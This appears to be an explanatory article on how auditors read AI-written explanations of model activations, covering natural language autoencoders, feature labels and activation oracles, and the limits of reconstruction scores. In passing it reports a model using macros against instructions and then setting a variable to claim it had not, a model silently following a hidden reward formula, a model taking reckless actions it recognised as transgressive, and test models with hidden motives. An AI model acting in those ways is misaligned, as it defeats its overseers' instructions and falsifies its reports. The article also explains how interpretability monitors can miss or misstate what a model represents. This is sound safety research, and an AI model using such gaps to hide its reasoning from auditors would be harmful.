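# Where auditors look when they read AI-written explanations of model internals

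## What explanations of model internals are and who reads them

An explanation of model internals is a short text in plain English that describes what a language model represents internally at one moment while it runs. Usually another language model writes it. AI developers read these explanations to find things that a model leaves out of its answers, such as a suspicion that the conversation is a safety test. Many tools that produce these explanations also attach a fidelity score, an automatically computed number meant to indicate how well the text matches the internal state. The score supports only part of the text, and readers can't easily tell which part.

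Much of the recent work concerns the natural language autoencoder (NLA), a pair of models that translates an internal state into words and back. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) applied the method to the company's Claude models. In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 has to complete a rhyming couplet after the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and a line break. The NLA's explanation of the model's state at that line break has five paragraphs. The first opens with "Limerick/poem structure with humorous punchline pattern" and offers endings such as "Because he was a greedy rabbit". The second mentions a header, "Foolish poetry!". The third describes casual writing exercises and quotes the sentence "Wearing my white jacket, painting in the summer." The fourth is about a joke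 template. The fifth describes the end of the input and gives the final token as "rabbit", followed by a new line.

A reader's eye probably goes to the word "rabbit", which appears in all five paragraphs, and to the sentences in quotation marks, because they look like evidence. This is a guess, since no known study has tracked the gaze of people reading such explanations. The model's behaviour supports the mentions of "rabbit". Opus 4.6 went on to end its line with that word, and when the researchers pushed the internal state from rabbit towards mouse, the rhyme changed roughly half the time. The white jacket is a confabulation, which is the researchers' term for a confident statement with no basis in the input or the internal state. No such sentence was in the input, and Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), written for a general audience, presents it as an example of an invented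 detail. The fifth paragraph is false as a description of the input, because the words before the line break were "grab it", but it may still reflect the rhyme that the model was about to use.

### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words, punctuation marks or line breaks. It processes them through a stack of layers, computing a long list of numbers for each token at each layer. Each list is called an activation, and later layers compute their activations from earlier ones. A token's activations can depend on the tokens before it but not on those after it. This makes a trace of "rabbit" at the line break interesting, since the model had not yet written the word.

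Each explanation describes an activation at one layer and one position. A transcript of a thousand tokens has a thousand activations at any single layer, and an NLA writes a separate text of up to about 500 tokens for each. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call it impractical to read the explanations for every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens, so someone has to choose the positions. Someone also has to choose the layer, which can affect what the explanations reveal. In a test model trained to have a hidden motive, an NLA for a layer just before the midpoint revealed the motive, while NLAs for a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned only particular habits that followed from it.

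Most outside users read the layer that a tool's developers chose. The public demonstration, Neuronpedia's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reads layer 53 of a Llama model and layer 41 of a Gemma model. The NLA that Anthropic's researchers released for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, reads layer 20.

### How an NLA works

The method starts with three copies of one language model. The first, the target, stays frozen and supplies the activations. The other two become the two halves of the NLA: the verbalizer, which writes the explanation, and the reconstructor, which rebuilds the activation from the explanation.

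The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt with instructions to describe a vector (a list of numbers) in four or five snippets of text. One token in the prompt is a placeholder. Each token normally enters a model as a vector, but the software replaces the placeholder's vector with the activation multiplied by a constant. The verbalizer then writes its explanation token by token, with some randomness, so the wording differs between runs on the same activation.

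The reconstructor is a copy of the target, cut off after the layer the activation came from. It receives only the explanation. One more learned transformation then converts the output at the last position of the reconstructor's final layer into a guess at the original activation.

Researchers use this round trip because, as Anthropic puts it, they do not know what thoughts an activation encodes, so they cannot check an explanation of it directly. They can check whether the text holds enough information to reconstruct the activation.

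Training takes two stages. The first is imitation, because an untrained verbalizer is a plain copy of the target, which has never received a mid-layer activation as input and produces nonsense when given one. The researchers cut snippets of text at random points, record the target's activation at the last token of each, and have another model, Claude Opus 4.5, summarize the snippet up to that point. The verbalizer learns to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. Claude is given the snippet but not the activation, so the summaries the verbalizer learns to imitate at this stage are educated guesses about what the activation contains.

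The second stage no longer uses the summaries. The verbalizer writes explanations for fresh activations, the reconstructor turns each explanation back into numbers, and the software measures the squared distance between the result and the original. Reinforcement learning (training by reward) makes the verbalizer more likely to write texts that lead to a small distance, while the reconstructor trains on the same texts to reduce the distance further. A penalty keeps the verbalizer from drifting too far from readable prose, but nothing in the objective rewards truth or legibility. In early experiments without the first stage, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw the text in some runs become garbled while the score went up.

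The usual score for an NLA is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h is an original activation, ĥ is the reconstructor's version of it, and h̄ is the mean activation over the whole collection of text. The squared double bars mean the sum of the squared differences between corresponding entries. A reconstructor that ignored the explanation and always returned the mean would make the two averages equal, for an FVE of 0. Perfect reconstruction gives 1. At an FVE of 0.7, the squared error is 30 per cent of the error from always returning the mean. The researchers first scale every activation to the same length, so the score measures only how well the vector's direction is reconstructed.

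The first stage typically gets an NLA to an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and the NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated finished between 0.6 and 0.8. FVE rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each equal gain takes more steps than the last. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, going from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on sixteen H100 chips. The Qwen NLA's download page on Hugging Face, *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av*, lists an FVE of 0.752, measured on the same kind of text that the NLA trained on.

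FVE is an average over many activations. A user can also compute the reconstruction error for a single explanation, but this measures the explanation as a whole, not each statement separately. The error can be low even when many of the statements are false. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a sentence can pick out the right activation and still describe it wrongly. Denamganaï (2026) proves in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* that no reconstruction score can certify what a reader will learn from the text.

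### Where the format comes from

NLA explanations consist of a few short paragraphs, each opening with a topic phrase. They include quoted fragments and close with a paragraph about the last token. This shared layout comes from the prompt that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude for the training summaries. They described a language model that has to predict what follows a snippet, and asked for the four or five most important features the model would use. They told Claude to focus on what the model "must be 'thinking about'" where the text ends, invited specific examples from the text, and required the final feature to describe the very end of the sequence.

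In one published training example, the snippet recounts a purge of Korean officials in 1519 and breaks off in the middle of a name, at "the Annals of the Jos". Claude's summary has five paragraphs. The first says that the name of the Joseon dynasty needs completing. The next three cover the sequence of events, the formal chronicle style and the habit of quoting dialogue, and the last returns to the unfinished name and what must follow it. The rabbit explanation has the same structure, including a fifth paragraph on the final token.

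The layout is hard to change. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a write-up of experiments from the summer of 2026, describes retraining an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B on altered summaries. In one run, the researchers appended the same sentence to every summary, a demand for the destruction of Carthage. The verbalizer learned to add the sentence in the first stage of training but stopped within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, presumably because a sentence that never varies doesn't help reconstruction. In another run, they told Claude to make every statement in the summaries false. The resulting NLA wrote mostly false statements but kept the layout. Given a passage about gym equipment that stopped at "exer", both this NLA and the normally trained one ended with a paragraph on that fragment and how it might continue. Lin and Chanin (2026) report in *Natural Language Autoencoders* that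 the NLAs on Neuronpedia, an open platform for interpretability research, similarly write two paragraphs on the wider context and a third on the token itself.

Much of what makes an explanation look authoritative was there before the NLA learned anything from reconstruction. The topic headings, the quotation marks and the descriptions of a mind at work all come from Claude's summaries. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that the prompt "deliberately leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases, which they did not study carefully. A quotation in an explanation therefore partly reflects the style of those summaries, and it may or may not match anything in the input.

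### Feature labels and activation oracles

Auditors also meet two other kinds of explanation. The older one is the feature label. A sparse autoencoder breaks each activation into a small number of components from a large learned dictionary, and researchers call the dictionary's entries features. To label a feature, researchers collect the passages that activate it most strongly and ask a language model, in Lin and Chanin's paraphrase, "what's the pattern in these text snippets?" The answer is a short phrase describing a component that recurs across many texts, whereas an NLA explanation describes one moment in one text. Labels can also be scored automatically. Lin and Chanin tried scoring them with an NLA and found that comparing the label with the verbalizer's text worked acceptably, while feeding the label to the reconstructor worked badly.

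Researchers can also train a model to write the labels. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) did this, using the results of existing interpretability methods as the correct answers. A model trained to explain its own features generally explained them better than a different model did, even when the other model was more capable.

An activation oracle answers a user's questions about an activation, such as what language the text is in or whether the model is aware of an evaluation. Researchers train it on questions whose answers they already know, such as questions about a hidden instruction in the prompt. It has no reconstructor, so its answers come without a measure like FVE. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that an oracle can produce a plausible answer based on the question's wording, and that simple rewordings moved their oracles' test scores by about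 ten per cent in either direction. They give more weight to a theme that appears in an NLA's output without a question about it. That seems right as far as it goes, although the summaries used to train an NLA can also influence which themes appear.

### Who reads the output

The first readers are auditors, who examine a model for unsafe or hidden behaviour. Auditors at Anthropic used NLAs before the release of Claude Opus 4.6 and in the audit of Claude Mythos Preview. They can check whether a quoted sentence was in the transcript, but they cannot look up what the model was thinking.

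AI systems also read these explanations. In one experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave an auditing agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 a set of tools that included an NLA, and had it write a report on what was wrong with a test model. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) had a Claude agent choose individual neurons for safety work, partly by reading automatic descriptions of them. A person who reads such an agent's results gets its interpretation of what another model wrote about the model under study.

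Anyone can try the method on Neuronpedia, which links to the limitations and gives a general warning that NLAs can produce unexpected or incorrect explanations. The same warning appears whether the explanation on the screen is sound or invented. Policymakers and the public are more likely to encounter the output second-hand, in the documents that developers publish about new models. In its summary of its tests of Claude Mythos 5, for example, Anthropic concedes that the model sometimes takes reckless actions for a user and adds that "interpretability analyses indicate that it is aware that these actions are transgressive". Demand for statements like this is growing. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) lists "legible public communication about the causes of misalignment" among the needs that now guide Anthropic's interpretability team.

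Findings can lose their hedges when they are retold. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a case in which a model used macros against instructions and then set a variable to indicate that it had not. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, retelling the case, write that NLA explanations "suggest" the model was reasoning about a grader. A newsletter writer, akulakov, in *Claude Mythos Preview hides its reasoning*, quotes two phrases from the verbalizer and then states that the model "reasoned about deception internally". That may be true, but the writer treated a tool's description of an activation as a fact about the model without checking it. This is a single newsletter, so it doesn't show what readers generally do.

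Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of checking for oneself, would make this common. So would overreliance, which means accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong. Researchers have studied both in people who use other kinds of AI advice, sometimes with eye tracking, so applying their results to auditors who read about activations is an inference. Where someone looks also doesn't show whether they believe what they read. Someone who stares at the mention of the white jacket may be about to search the transcript for it, or may be accepting it without checking.

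An explanation is easier to assess as a set of claims that can each be checked separately. A claim about the input is context-supported if the input bears it out, and the claim about the jacket fails this test. A claim is score-dependent if deleting or altering it lowers the fidelity score, which does not make it true. A claim is intervention-checked if researchers have changed the internal state and observed whether the model's behaviour changed to match, as they did with the rabbit. Explanations present all these claims in the same confident prose, usually with a single score. Do readers believe only the claims that somebody has checked, or the rest as well?

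## What a reconstruction score can and cannot certify

A high reconstruction score is good evidence that an explanation contains information about the activation, because the reconstructor has only the text to work from. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* that the score, suitably rescaled, gives a lower bound on how much information explanations carry about activations. They also trained NLAs for three open models and had another language model answer questions from the explanations alone. To check that the answers relied on more than the general topic, they compared each explanation with one for a very similar text that had a different right answer. The matching explanation's advantage roughly doubled within the first few hundred steps of reinforcement learning.

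An explanation can get a high reconstruction score without being true, because a false statement can help the reconstructor if its wording points towards the right vector.

### Identifying a state and describing it

Šekrst and Geld divide explanations into two kinds of clause. An identifying clause picks out which internal state is meant, and a characterizing clause describes what the state does or what the model is thinking. In their example, the identifying clause is that a state is active on apologetic words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the characterizing clause is that it reflects the model's decision to break bad news gently.

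The explanation could keep its second clause (assumed here to be true), drop it, or replace it with a false one, such as a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class. In an invented example, the first clause alone gives a squared error of 0.50. Adding the true clause might leave the error at 0.50, if the reconstructor already had everything it needed, or lower it to 0.47. The false clause might raise the error to 0.52. But if the activation also reflects how formal the passage is, words about social class could lower the error to 0.46, and the false version would score best. The ranking depends only on how close each wording brings the reconstructed vector to the original activation, so truth affects it only if true wording tends to bring the vector closer.

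An intervention would distinguish the three versions. The version with the true clause predicts that strengthening the state will make the model soften bad news more. The version with the false clause predicts some other change, and the version without a second clause makes no prediction.

A description can also be true and still leave out what an auditor needs. In an earlier Anthropic experiment, researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found an internal feature for Texas that became active before the answer. When they replaced it with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". Šekrst and Geld imagine two descriptions of an activation representing Texas, "the state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State". If the reconstructor recovered only Texas from each, the two would score equally, although only the first gives a reader any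 idea of how the model got from Dallas to Austin. Šekrst and Geld admit the example is idealized, since a real activation contains much more than Texas.

The two kinds of clause are sometimes hard to separate. In "the model is planning to end the line with rabbit", "rabbit" helps to locate the vector, while "planning" characterizes it. A good score for the whole phrase might come entirely from "rabbit".

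Denamganaï's proof that no score can certify what a reader will learn starts from a working NLA. Make the verbalizer swap two words everywhere, so that it writes "penalty" for "reward" and "reward" for "penalty". Then make the reconstructor swap them back before it reads the text. The changes cancel, so every reconstruction and every score stays the same, but a person who doesn't know about the swap now reads the opposite of what the text meant before. The same holds for any one-to-one relabelling σ of the possible texts. With V for the verbalizer and R for the reconstructor:

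(R ∘ σ⁻¹) ∘ (σ ∘ V) = R ∘ V

The proof doesn't show that real NLAs swap words, and Denamganaï leaves open whether better scores and more readable explanations usually go together in practice. Training on Claude's summaries also pushes the verbalizer towards ordinary English. But *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) found private codes in all five standard training runs of a small artificial system, meaning that the reconstructor relied on false wording.

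Denamganaï also measured the gap between identifying a conversation and describing it correctly. For each of roughly 95 conversations per model, a language model wrote a short true account of one aspect of the conversation, then made false versions by changing one or two claims. Automated judges had to rank the true account first. Their score was the share of the distance they covered from a baseline with shuffled evidence to a perfect ranking. When the false options were accounts of other conversations, judges using the NLA's explanation or the activation scored 58 to 74 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B. When the false options were the edited versions, a language model reading the explanation scored only 12 per cent for Qwen and about 25 per cent for Gemma-3-12B. It scored 92 to 100 per cent when given the transcript instead.

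Those accounts concerned only the input, which an auditor can look up anyway. Denamganaï's other test was about the model's processing, specifically whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer. A simple linear classifier could detect this from the activation, but the NLA explanations never mentioned the hint. All the judges in these tests were automated, so the figures could differ for human readers.

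### Useful information that earns no reward

Conversely, the score can fail to reward true and useful information. Lek and colleagues show this with a short calculation. NLA training scales both the activation h and the reconstructor's guess u to length 1, so the squared distance between them is 2 − 2(h·u). The dot product h·u is 1 if the vectors point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

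An explanation z usually fits many possible activations, and the reconstructor has to make one guess for all of them. Averaging over those activations replaces h with their mean, μ(z), which statisticians call the conditional mean. The best guess points in the direction of that mean, so:

lowest achievable loss = 2 − 2‖μ(z)‖

The reconstruction score depends only on the length of the conditional mean, so an explanation that rules out some possibilities without lengthening that mean does not score higher, even with a perfect reconstructor.

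Their example has four equally likely activations, right (1, 0), left (−1, 0), up (0, 1) and down (0, −1). The mean is (0, 0), so the lowest loss is 2. An explanation that the activation is horizontal rules out up and down. This is real information, but right and left also average to (0, 0), so the lowest loss is still 2. If the reconstructor guesses (1, 0), the squared error is 0 half the time and 4 the other half.

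An explanation that the activation points either right or up also rules out two of the four possibilities, but the mean of the remaining two is (0.5, 0.5), which has a length of about 0.71. The lowest loss falls to about 0.59. The two explanations are equally informative, but only the second earns a reward. Real activations have thousands of entries and probably don't cancel this neatly, so the example shows that the blind spot exists but not that it is large.

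In Flow-NLA, the alternative that Lek and colleagues propose, the reconstructor receives the explanation and a noisy copy of the activation, and has to predict the noise. The software measures the error across a range of noise levels, and the verbalizer gets a higher reward when the total error is smaller.

In the illustration, the true activation is (1, 0), and the noisy copy, after rescaling, is at (0.55, 0.5), almost as close to up as to right. Without an explanation, the best estimate of the activation is a compromise of about (0.48, 0.41), with a squared error of 0.44. The explanation "horizontal" rules out up, which moves the best estimate to about (0.91, 0) and cuts the error to less than 0.01. On average over the whole range of noise, the explanation adds about log 2 nats of reward, or one bit, the information gained by halving the number of equally likely possibilities.

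The noisy copy of the activation is most useful at intermediate noise levels, where the reward depends on the whole spread of activations that fit the explanation, not only on their mean. If the copy is almost clean, the reconstructor hardly needs the text, and if it is almost pure noise, the task becomes ordinary reconstruction again.

In Lek and colleagues' tests, Flow-NLA explanations were about as useful as ordinary ones and contained fewer unsupported claims. But the new reward still measures how well a text predicts an activation. The researchers acknowledge that it may favor unsupported wording and doesn't guarantee a faithful account of the mechanism. Flow-NLA would also reward the false clause about social class if that clause helped to remove the noise.

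### One number for many claims

Auditors often want to know whether they can believe a particular sentence in an explanation. The reconstruction score is least informative for this purpose, because even the error for a single explanation covers the whole text. If an explanation with ten claims reconstructs well, the score doesn't show whether all ten contributed or only two did.

This affects training as well as reading. Dingeto points out that the objective doesn't penalize a false version of a claim if it leads to the same reconstruction as the true one. From a claim-by-claim audit of the Qwen NLA, Dingeto concludes that the score reflects the gist of the input and not its specific facts. Recomputing the score after deleting or altering a claim shows only whether the score depends on that claim.

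In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested NLAs on auditing tasks, such as bringing out knowledge that a model holds but doesn't state, or catching a silent fabrication. Results on every task improved early in training, but extended training made some of them worse. FVE normally keeps rising as training continues, so an auditor who chose between two versions of an NLA by FVE alone could pick the one that is worse at the task.

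### What the scores for other tools measure

Feature labels and activation oracles have scores of their own, and each involves a different comparison.

| Score | What it compares | What a high value supports |
|---|---|---|
| FVE, for NLAs | The rebuilt activation and the original | The texts carry information about the activations |
| Simulation, for feature labels | How strongly a model expects the feature to fire on each token, given the label, and how strongly it does fire | The label predicts the feature's activity |
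| Detection, for feature labels | The passages a model picks out, given the label, and the passages where the feature fires | The label predicts which passages activate the feature |
| Fuzzing, for feature labels | A model's verdict, given the label, on whether the marked tokens are the right ones, and the recorded activity | The label predicts which tokens activate the feature |
| Benchmark accuracy, for activation oracles | The oracle's answers and answers that researchers already know | The oracle is often right about questions of that kind |

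Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced simulation scoring in 2023, and Paulo and colleagues added detection and fuzzing tests, which take less compute, in 2024. Unlike an NLA explanation, a label must yield predictions about when a feature will fire, and those predictions can be wrong. This is an advantage, but researchers have since found several problems with the scores.

A label can score well even if the feature reflects nothing the model learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomized the weights of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They then trained sparse autoencoders on the original and randomized models and scored the labels for the resulting features by fuzzing. In the larger models, the scores for the random networks were close to those for the trained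 ones. A control that replaced the input words with noise scored near chance. The random networks' features tended to fire on one or a few particular tokens, which made them easy to label correctly. The labels may well have been accurate, but an accurate label for such a feature reveals little about what the model has learned.

A scorer may also be able to do well without the label. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) examined 1,001 fuzzing runs stored on Neuronpedia for GPT-2 small. The incorrectly marked examples had about 3.6 marks each and the correctly marked ones about 1.9. A rule that counted the marks and ignored the label reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two groups) of 0.969, while the language models that had the labels reached 0.838. A scorer could therefore pass this version of the test with a worthless label, though this doesn't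 prove that the language models counted marks.

The choice of metric matters too. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) ran sanity checks on 18 metrics and found that several popular ones failed, including recall, the share of a neuron's activity that the label covers. A label that covered all text would have perfect recall. Correlation was among the metrics that passed.

Even a sound metric of this sort only measures how well a label predicts when a feature fires, and the feature's effect on the model can be quite different from what the label suggests. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) scores features separately for the input patterns they capture and for their influence on the output. Features that scored high on input but low on output had little effect when used for steering (adding a vector to the model's activations to change its behaviour).

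*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) gives an example similar to the one about "sorry" and "unfortunately". The texts that most strongly activated one feature were disclaimers such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions", so its working label was "AI self-disclaimer". When the researchers strengthened the feature and asked the model whether it was sentient, one answer included the words "I am deep in contemplation and introspection". Steering this strongly also damaged the writing. Only 12 of 96 answers were free of heavy repetition, compared with 89 without steering. That damage makes the result harder to interpret, but the example gives little support to the idea that the feature makes the model produce disclaimers.

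Benchmark accuracy has a different strength, because it checks statements about a model's hidden knowledge against the truth. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) tested their oracles on models trained to keep secrets. In one game the oracle named the secret word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier interpretability method. In another game, with hidden instructions, the figures were 59 and 52 per cent. But these results cover only particular sets of questions. An auditor who asks about a new model gets an answer with no score, and Karvonen and colleagues warn that the oracle often answers even when its confidence is low, because it wasn't trained to express uncertainty.

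*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) compares five ways of measuring an oracle's confidence in its answers. It tests them on four oracles, which found the secret word between 17 and 65 per cent of the time. Asking an oracle to rate its own confidence gave no useful signal. In one pair of examples, the oracle rated both a correct and an incorrect answer at 100 per cent. Asking the question twenty times and counting how often the same answer came back worked much better, giving 75 per cent for the correct answer and 10 per cent for the incorrect one. The best method was to have the oracle score every candidate word directly, but this requires an auditor to list the candidates beforehand, which seems hard to do for a question about what a model is planning. An auditor of a production model would also usually lack an answer key for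 checking whether the confidence figures were right.

### Does steering show that the explanations are true?

The best reply to these doubts is that editing an explanation can change what the model does. We wouldn't expect this if the words had no connection to the model's internal states.

In the rabbit experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the explanation at the line break, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran the original and edited texts through the reconstructor, took the difference between the two resulting vectors, and added it at various strengths to the model's activation at that position. This worked about half the time. At sufficient strength, the couplet stopped ending in "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, though some results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing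 the whole activation with the one rebuilt from the edited text had no effect on Claude Opus 4.6. It worked consistently on the older Claude Haiku 3.5, with an NLA for the layer where earlier research had located the planning.

Since the word "mouse" was in the edited text, the vector may only have made the model more likely to write "mouse". A second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but put a formula in the system prompt that rewarded even numbers. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Without the formula, it always gave an odd number. The NLA's explanations described the model as knowing that even numbers earned a reward.

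The researchers edited these explanations so that even numbers were penalized and computed the difference vector as before. They averaged it over five explanations and added it at a single token just after the formula. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did with a random vector, and every answer was still a number. The edit changed only reward to penalty, so the vector can't have worked just by promoting a word in the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the explanation captures the model's belief about its situation. They also report that the model's behaviour here changes with small details of the prompt, and that the experiment doesn't seem to replicate on Anthropic's public interface.

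Šekrst and Geld accept that the edited words have causal effects. They respond that "mouse" picks out a different region of activation space from "rabbit", and the reconstructor's output moves there. This shows that the word designates a state, but not that the state plays the role the explanation gives it. The researchers answered that second question by steering the model and reading its output. The reconstruction score did not help answer it, because a word that led to the same region but described it wrongly would have scored just as well.

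They also offer a more modest reading of the reward experiment. The difference vector carries the content of the edit, so the model may react to it much as it would to a prompt stating that even numbers are penalized. In that case the state affects which number the model chooses, but the experiment can't show whether it is a belief, a representation of the instructions or a disposition towards certain outputs.

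The steering results count against a private code for these particular words. If the NLA had swapped the meanings of "reward" and "penalty", the edit should have pushed the model in the wrong direction. In the rabbit case, the results also support a characterizing claim, that the model was preparing a rhyme, because the rhyme changed when the state did. But this support comes from the intervention and covers only what the researchers edited and tested. They left the sentence about the white jacket unchanged in the edited text, so the intervention doesn't support that sentence, even though it had the same reconstruction score behind it.

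Šekrst and Geld suggest that auditors routinely edit a characterizing clause and check whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the score gives the clause no support. If it does, the auditor can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and see whether the model's behaviour fits the clause.

Even a successful check would leave doubt about some of the claims that matter most to auditors. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether NLAs detect a model's unspoken belief that it is being tested. They compared test transcripts with real use, steered the model towards and away from this belief, and rewrote test prompts to make them more realistic. The signs of awareness that the NLA reported generally changed in the expected direction. Šekrst and Geld reply that a state representing how artificial a prompt looks, or whether it is formatted like a benchmark,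 would change in the same way.

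## Experiments that delete or alter parts of an explanation

A reconstruction score covers a whole explanation, but anyone with the reconstructor can find which parts of the text the score depends on. They delete or change a passage and run the reconstructor again. If the new vector is further from the original activation than the old one was, the score depends on that passage.

Researchers have deleted or altered paragraphs, sentences, single claims and choices of wording in explanations. Most results suggest that the score depends on the general topic and the final token, and that specific details add very little.

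### Paragraphs and sentences

The NLA for Gemma-3-12B usually writes two short paragraphs on the wider context and a third on the final token. An informal experiment tested the effect of deleting these paragraphs from explanations for 40,000 random tokens, half from ordinary documents and half from chats. Deleting the first two paragraphs together raised the reconstruction error only a little, while deleting the last raised it far more.

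This is awkward for auditors because the last paragraph describes the final token, which they can already see. It also contains guesses about the next words, which could reveal something about the model's plans, but deleting the whole paragraph doesn't show whether the reconstructor was using those guesses or only the token's name. It probably relies heavily on the name. Tokens that are whole words were easier to reconstruct than spaces and punctuation marks, which makes sense because a word like "rhythmic" greatly narrows down what the model is likely to be representing, while a space can occur almost anywhere.

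A less interesting possibility is that the reconstructor does badly on any text without a paragraph about the final token, because nearly all its training texts had one. Replacing the paragraphs with ones from a random other explanation did even more damage than deleting them, so the reconstructor is at least sensitive to their content.

An experiment on Qwen2.5-7B gave a different result. The model solved school maths problems, and its NLA explained activations from around the point where the model stated its answer. The first sentence of the explanation mattered most, both for the reconstruction error and for whether the explanation contained the answer.

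The two findings may conflict, but the methods differ so much that it's hard to tell. In the maths experiment, the verbalizer rewrote the explanation from a given sentence onwards, 40 times per sentence, and the experiment compared versions in which that sentence came out differently. A new first sentence can change everything after it, so its measured effect includes the effects of those later changes, whereas deleting a paragraph leaves the rest of the text as it was. Sentences are also smaller than paragraphs, and the two experiments used different models.

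The choice of token also affects the score. The model writes a marker of four hash signs before its answer to a maths problem. At that marker, removing every mention of the answer from the explanation raised the error more for problems the model had got right than for those it had got wrong. There was no such difference at the answer itself. The score can therefore depend on different content at two nearby positions in the same solution, and there is no reason to expect random tokens from web pages and chats to match either position. Someone would have to apply both methods to the same explanations to find out whether the results really disagree.

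### Single claims

Auditors usually want to know about a particular claim, and a paragraph may contain several. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore deleted claims one at a time from explanations of Claude Opus 4.6's activations. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, extracted the checkable claims about the input and judged whether the input supported each one. The researchers then measured how much deleting each claim raised the reconstruction error.

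On average, deleting a true claim hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one. Among false claims, deleting one related to the topic hurt reconstruction more than deleting an unrelated one. For example, given a text about Korean historical records, the NLA named a source, the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", that the text did not include. Such a false claim can still steer the reconstructor towards the right subject.

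Both trends are noisy on individual transcripts, and the researchers call the reconstructor "only a weak per-claim verifier". Some of the noise may come from Haiku, which sometimes miscategorized claims. Either way, an auditor who deletes a claim and sees the error rise learns very little about whether the claim is true. The experiment covered only claims about the input. Claims about what the model was thinking had no labels to compare with, so it's unclear whether even the average trend holds for them.

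Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, and in the three open models that Lek and colleagues trained, confabulation rose as reconstruction improved. If true claims help reconstruction more than false ones, we might expect training to produce more of them, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did. Perhaps the advantage of a true claim is too small and inconsistent to have much influence on what the verbalizer learns to write.

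### Changing one detail

A drawback of deletion is that it removes several kinds of information at once. Suppose an explanation mentions a Korean king named Jungjong. If that claim is deleted, the reconstructor loses the name as well as hints that the text is about Korea and royalty. If the error rises, any of these losses could be the reason.

Dingeto's flip test changes only the detail. A language model rewrites one claim into a false alternative, for instance by putting in another king's name, and leaves the rest of the explanation alone. The test then compares the scores of the two versions, using a normalized score:

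r = (cos(ĥ, h) − floor) / (1 − floor)

Here cos(ĥ, h) measures how closely the direction of the reconstructed activation ĥ matches that of the original h, after centring. The floor is the average match between reconstructions and activations that they don't belong to. A score of 0 is therefore no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. For an explanation z, the effect of flipping claim c is:

Δr(c) = r(z) − r(z with c flipped)

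The claim counts as score-dependent if Δr(c) is above a chosen threshold.

Dingeto applied the test to the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B on ordinary web text. The explanations had an average score of 0.84, which looks reassuring. Of the 1,517 specific claims tested, very few were score-dependent:

| Smallest drop that counts | Share of claims | 95% interval | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 4.2% | 3.2–5.2% | 64 |
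| 0.05 | 2.1% | 1.5–2.9% | 32 |
| 0.10 | 1.6% | 1.0–2.2% | 24 |

Even at the lowest threshold, about 96 per cent of these details barely affect the score when changed one at a time. A reader who sees 0.84 next to an explanation containing a name, a date and a quotation should probably assume that the score supports none of the three. This is consistent with *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, which found that an NLA can reconstruct nearly as well as usual while writing almost nothing but implausible statements.

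However, the percentages are lower bounds because the test has low sensitivity. In one control, Dingeto appended statements to explanations and ranked them by the score to see whether this would recover a topic the activation was known to encode. It did so only 28 per cent of the time. The flip test could similarly miss details that the activation contains.

The result of a flip also depends on which false alternative the editor picks. In a separate experiment on Pythia-160M, a small language model, the explanations scored about 0.30, and replacing a true word with a random false one lowered the score by 0.173. When Dingeto searched for the false word that kept the score highest, the drop was only 0.022. Swapping one Korean king for another will presumably lower the score less than swapping him for a French admiral, although both versions are equally wrong about who the text mentions.

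Careless editing causes the opposite error. One of the two models that Dingeto tried as editors made valid edits only 68 per cent of the time. It often rewrote the surrounding text along with the claim, and these extra changes made claims look about seven times as likely to be score-dependent. The figures in the table come from the other model, whose edits were valid 99 per cent of the time. Random variation is a smaller concern, because 95 per cent of the flips that carried no signal moved the score by 0.017 or less, which is below even the lowest threshold.

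These results are consistent with those from deleting claims on Opus 4.6. The deletion experiments included broad claims about a text's theme, whereas the flip test covered only specific details, in a different and much smaller model. True and false claims can also differ on average even if few individual claims have a large effect.

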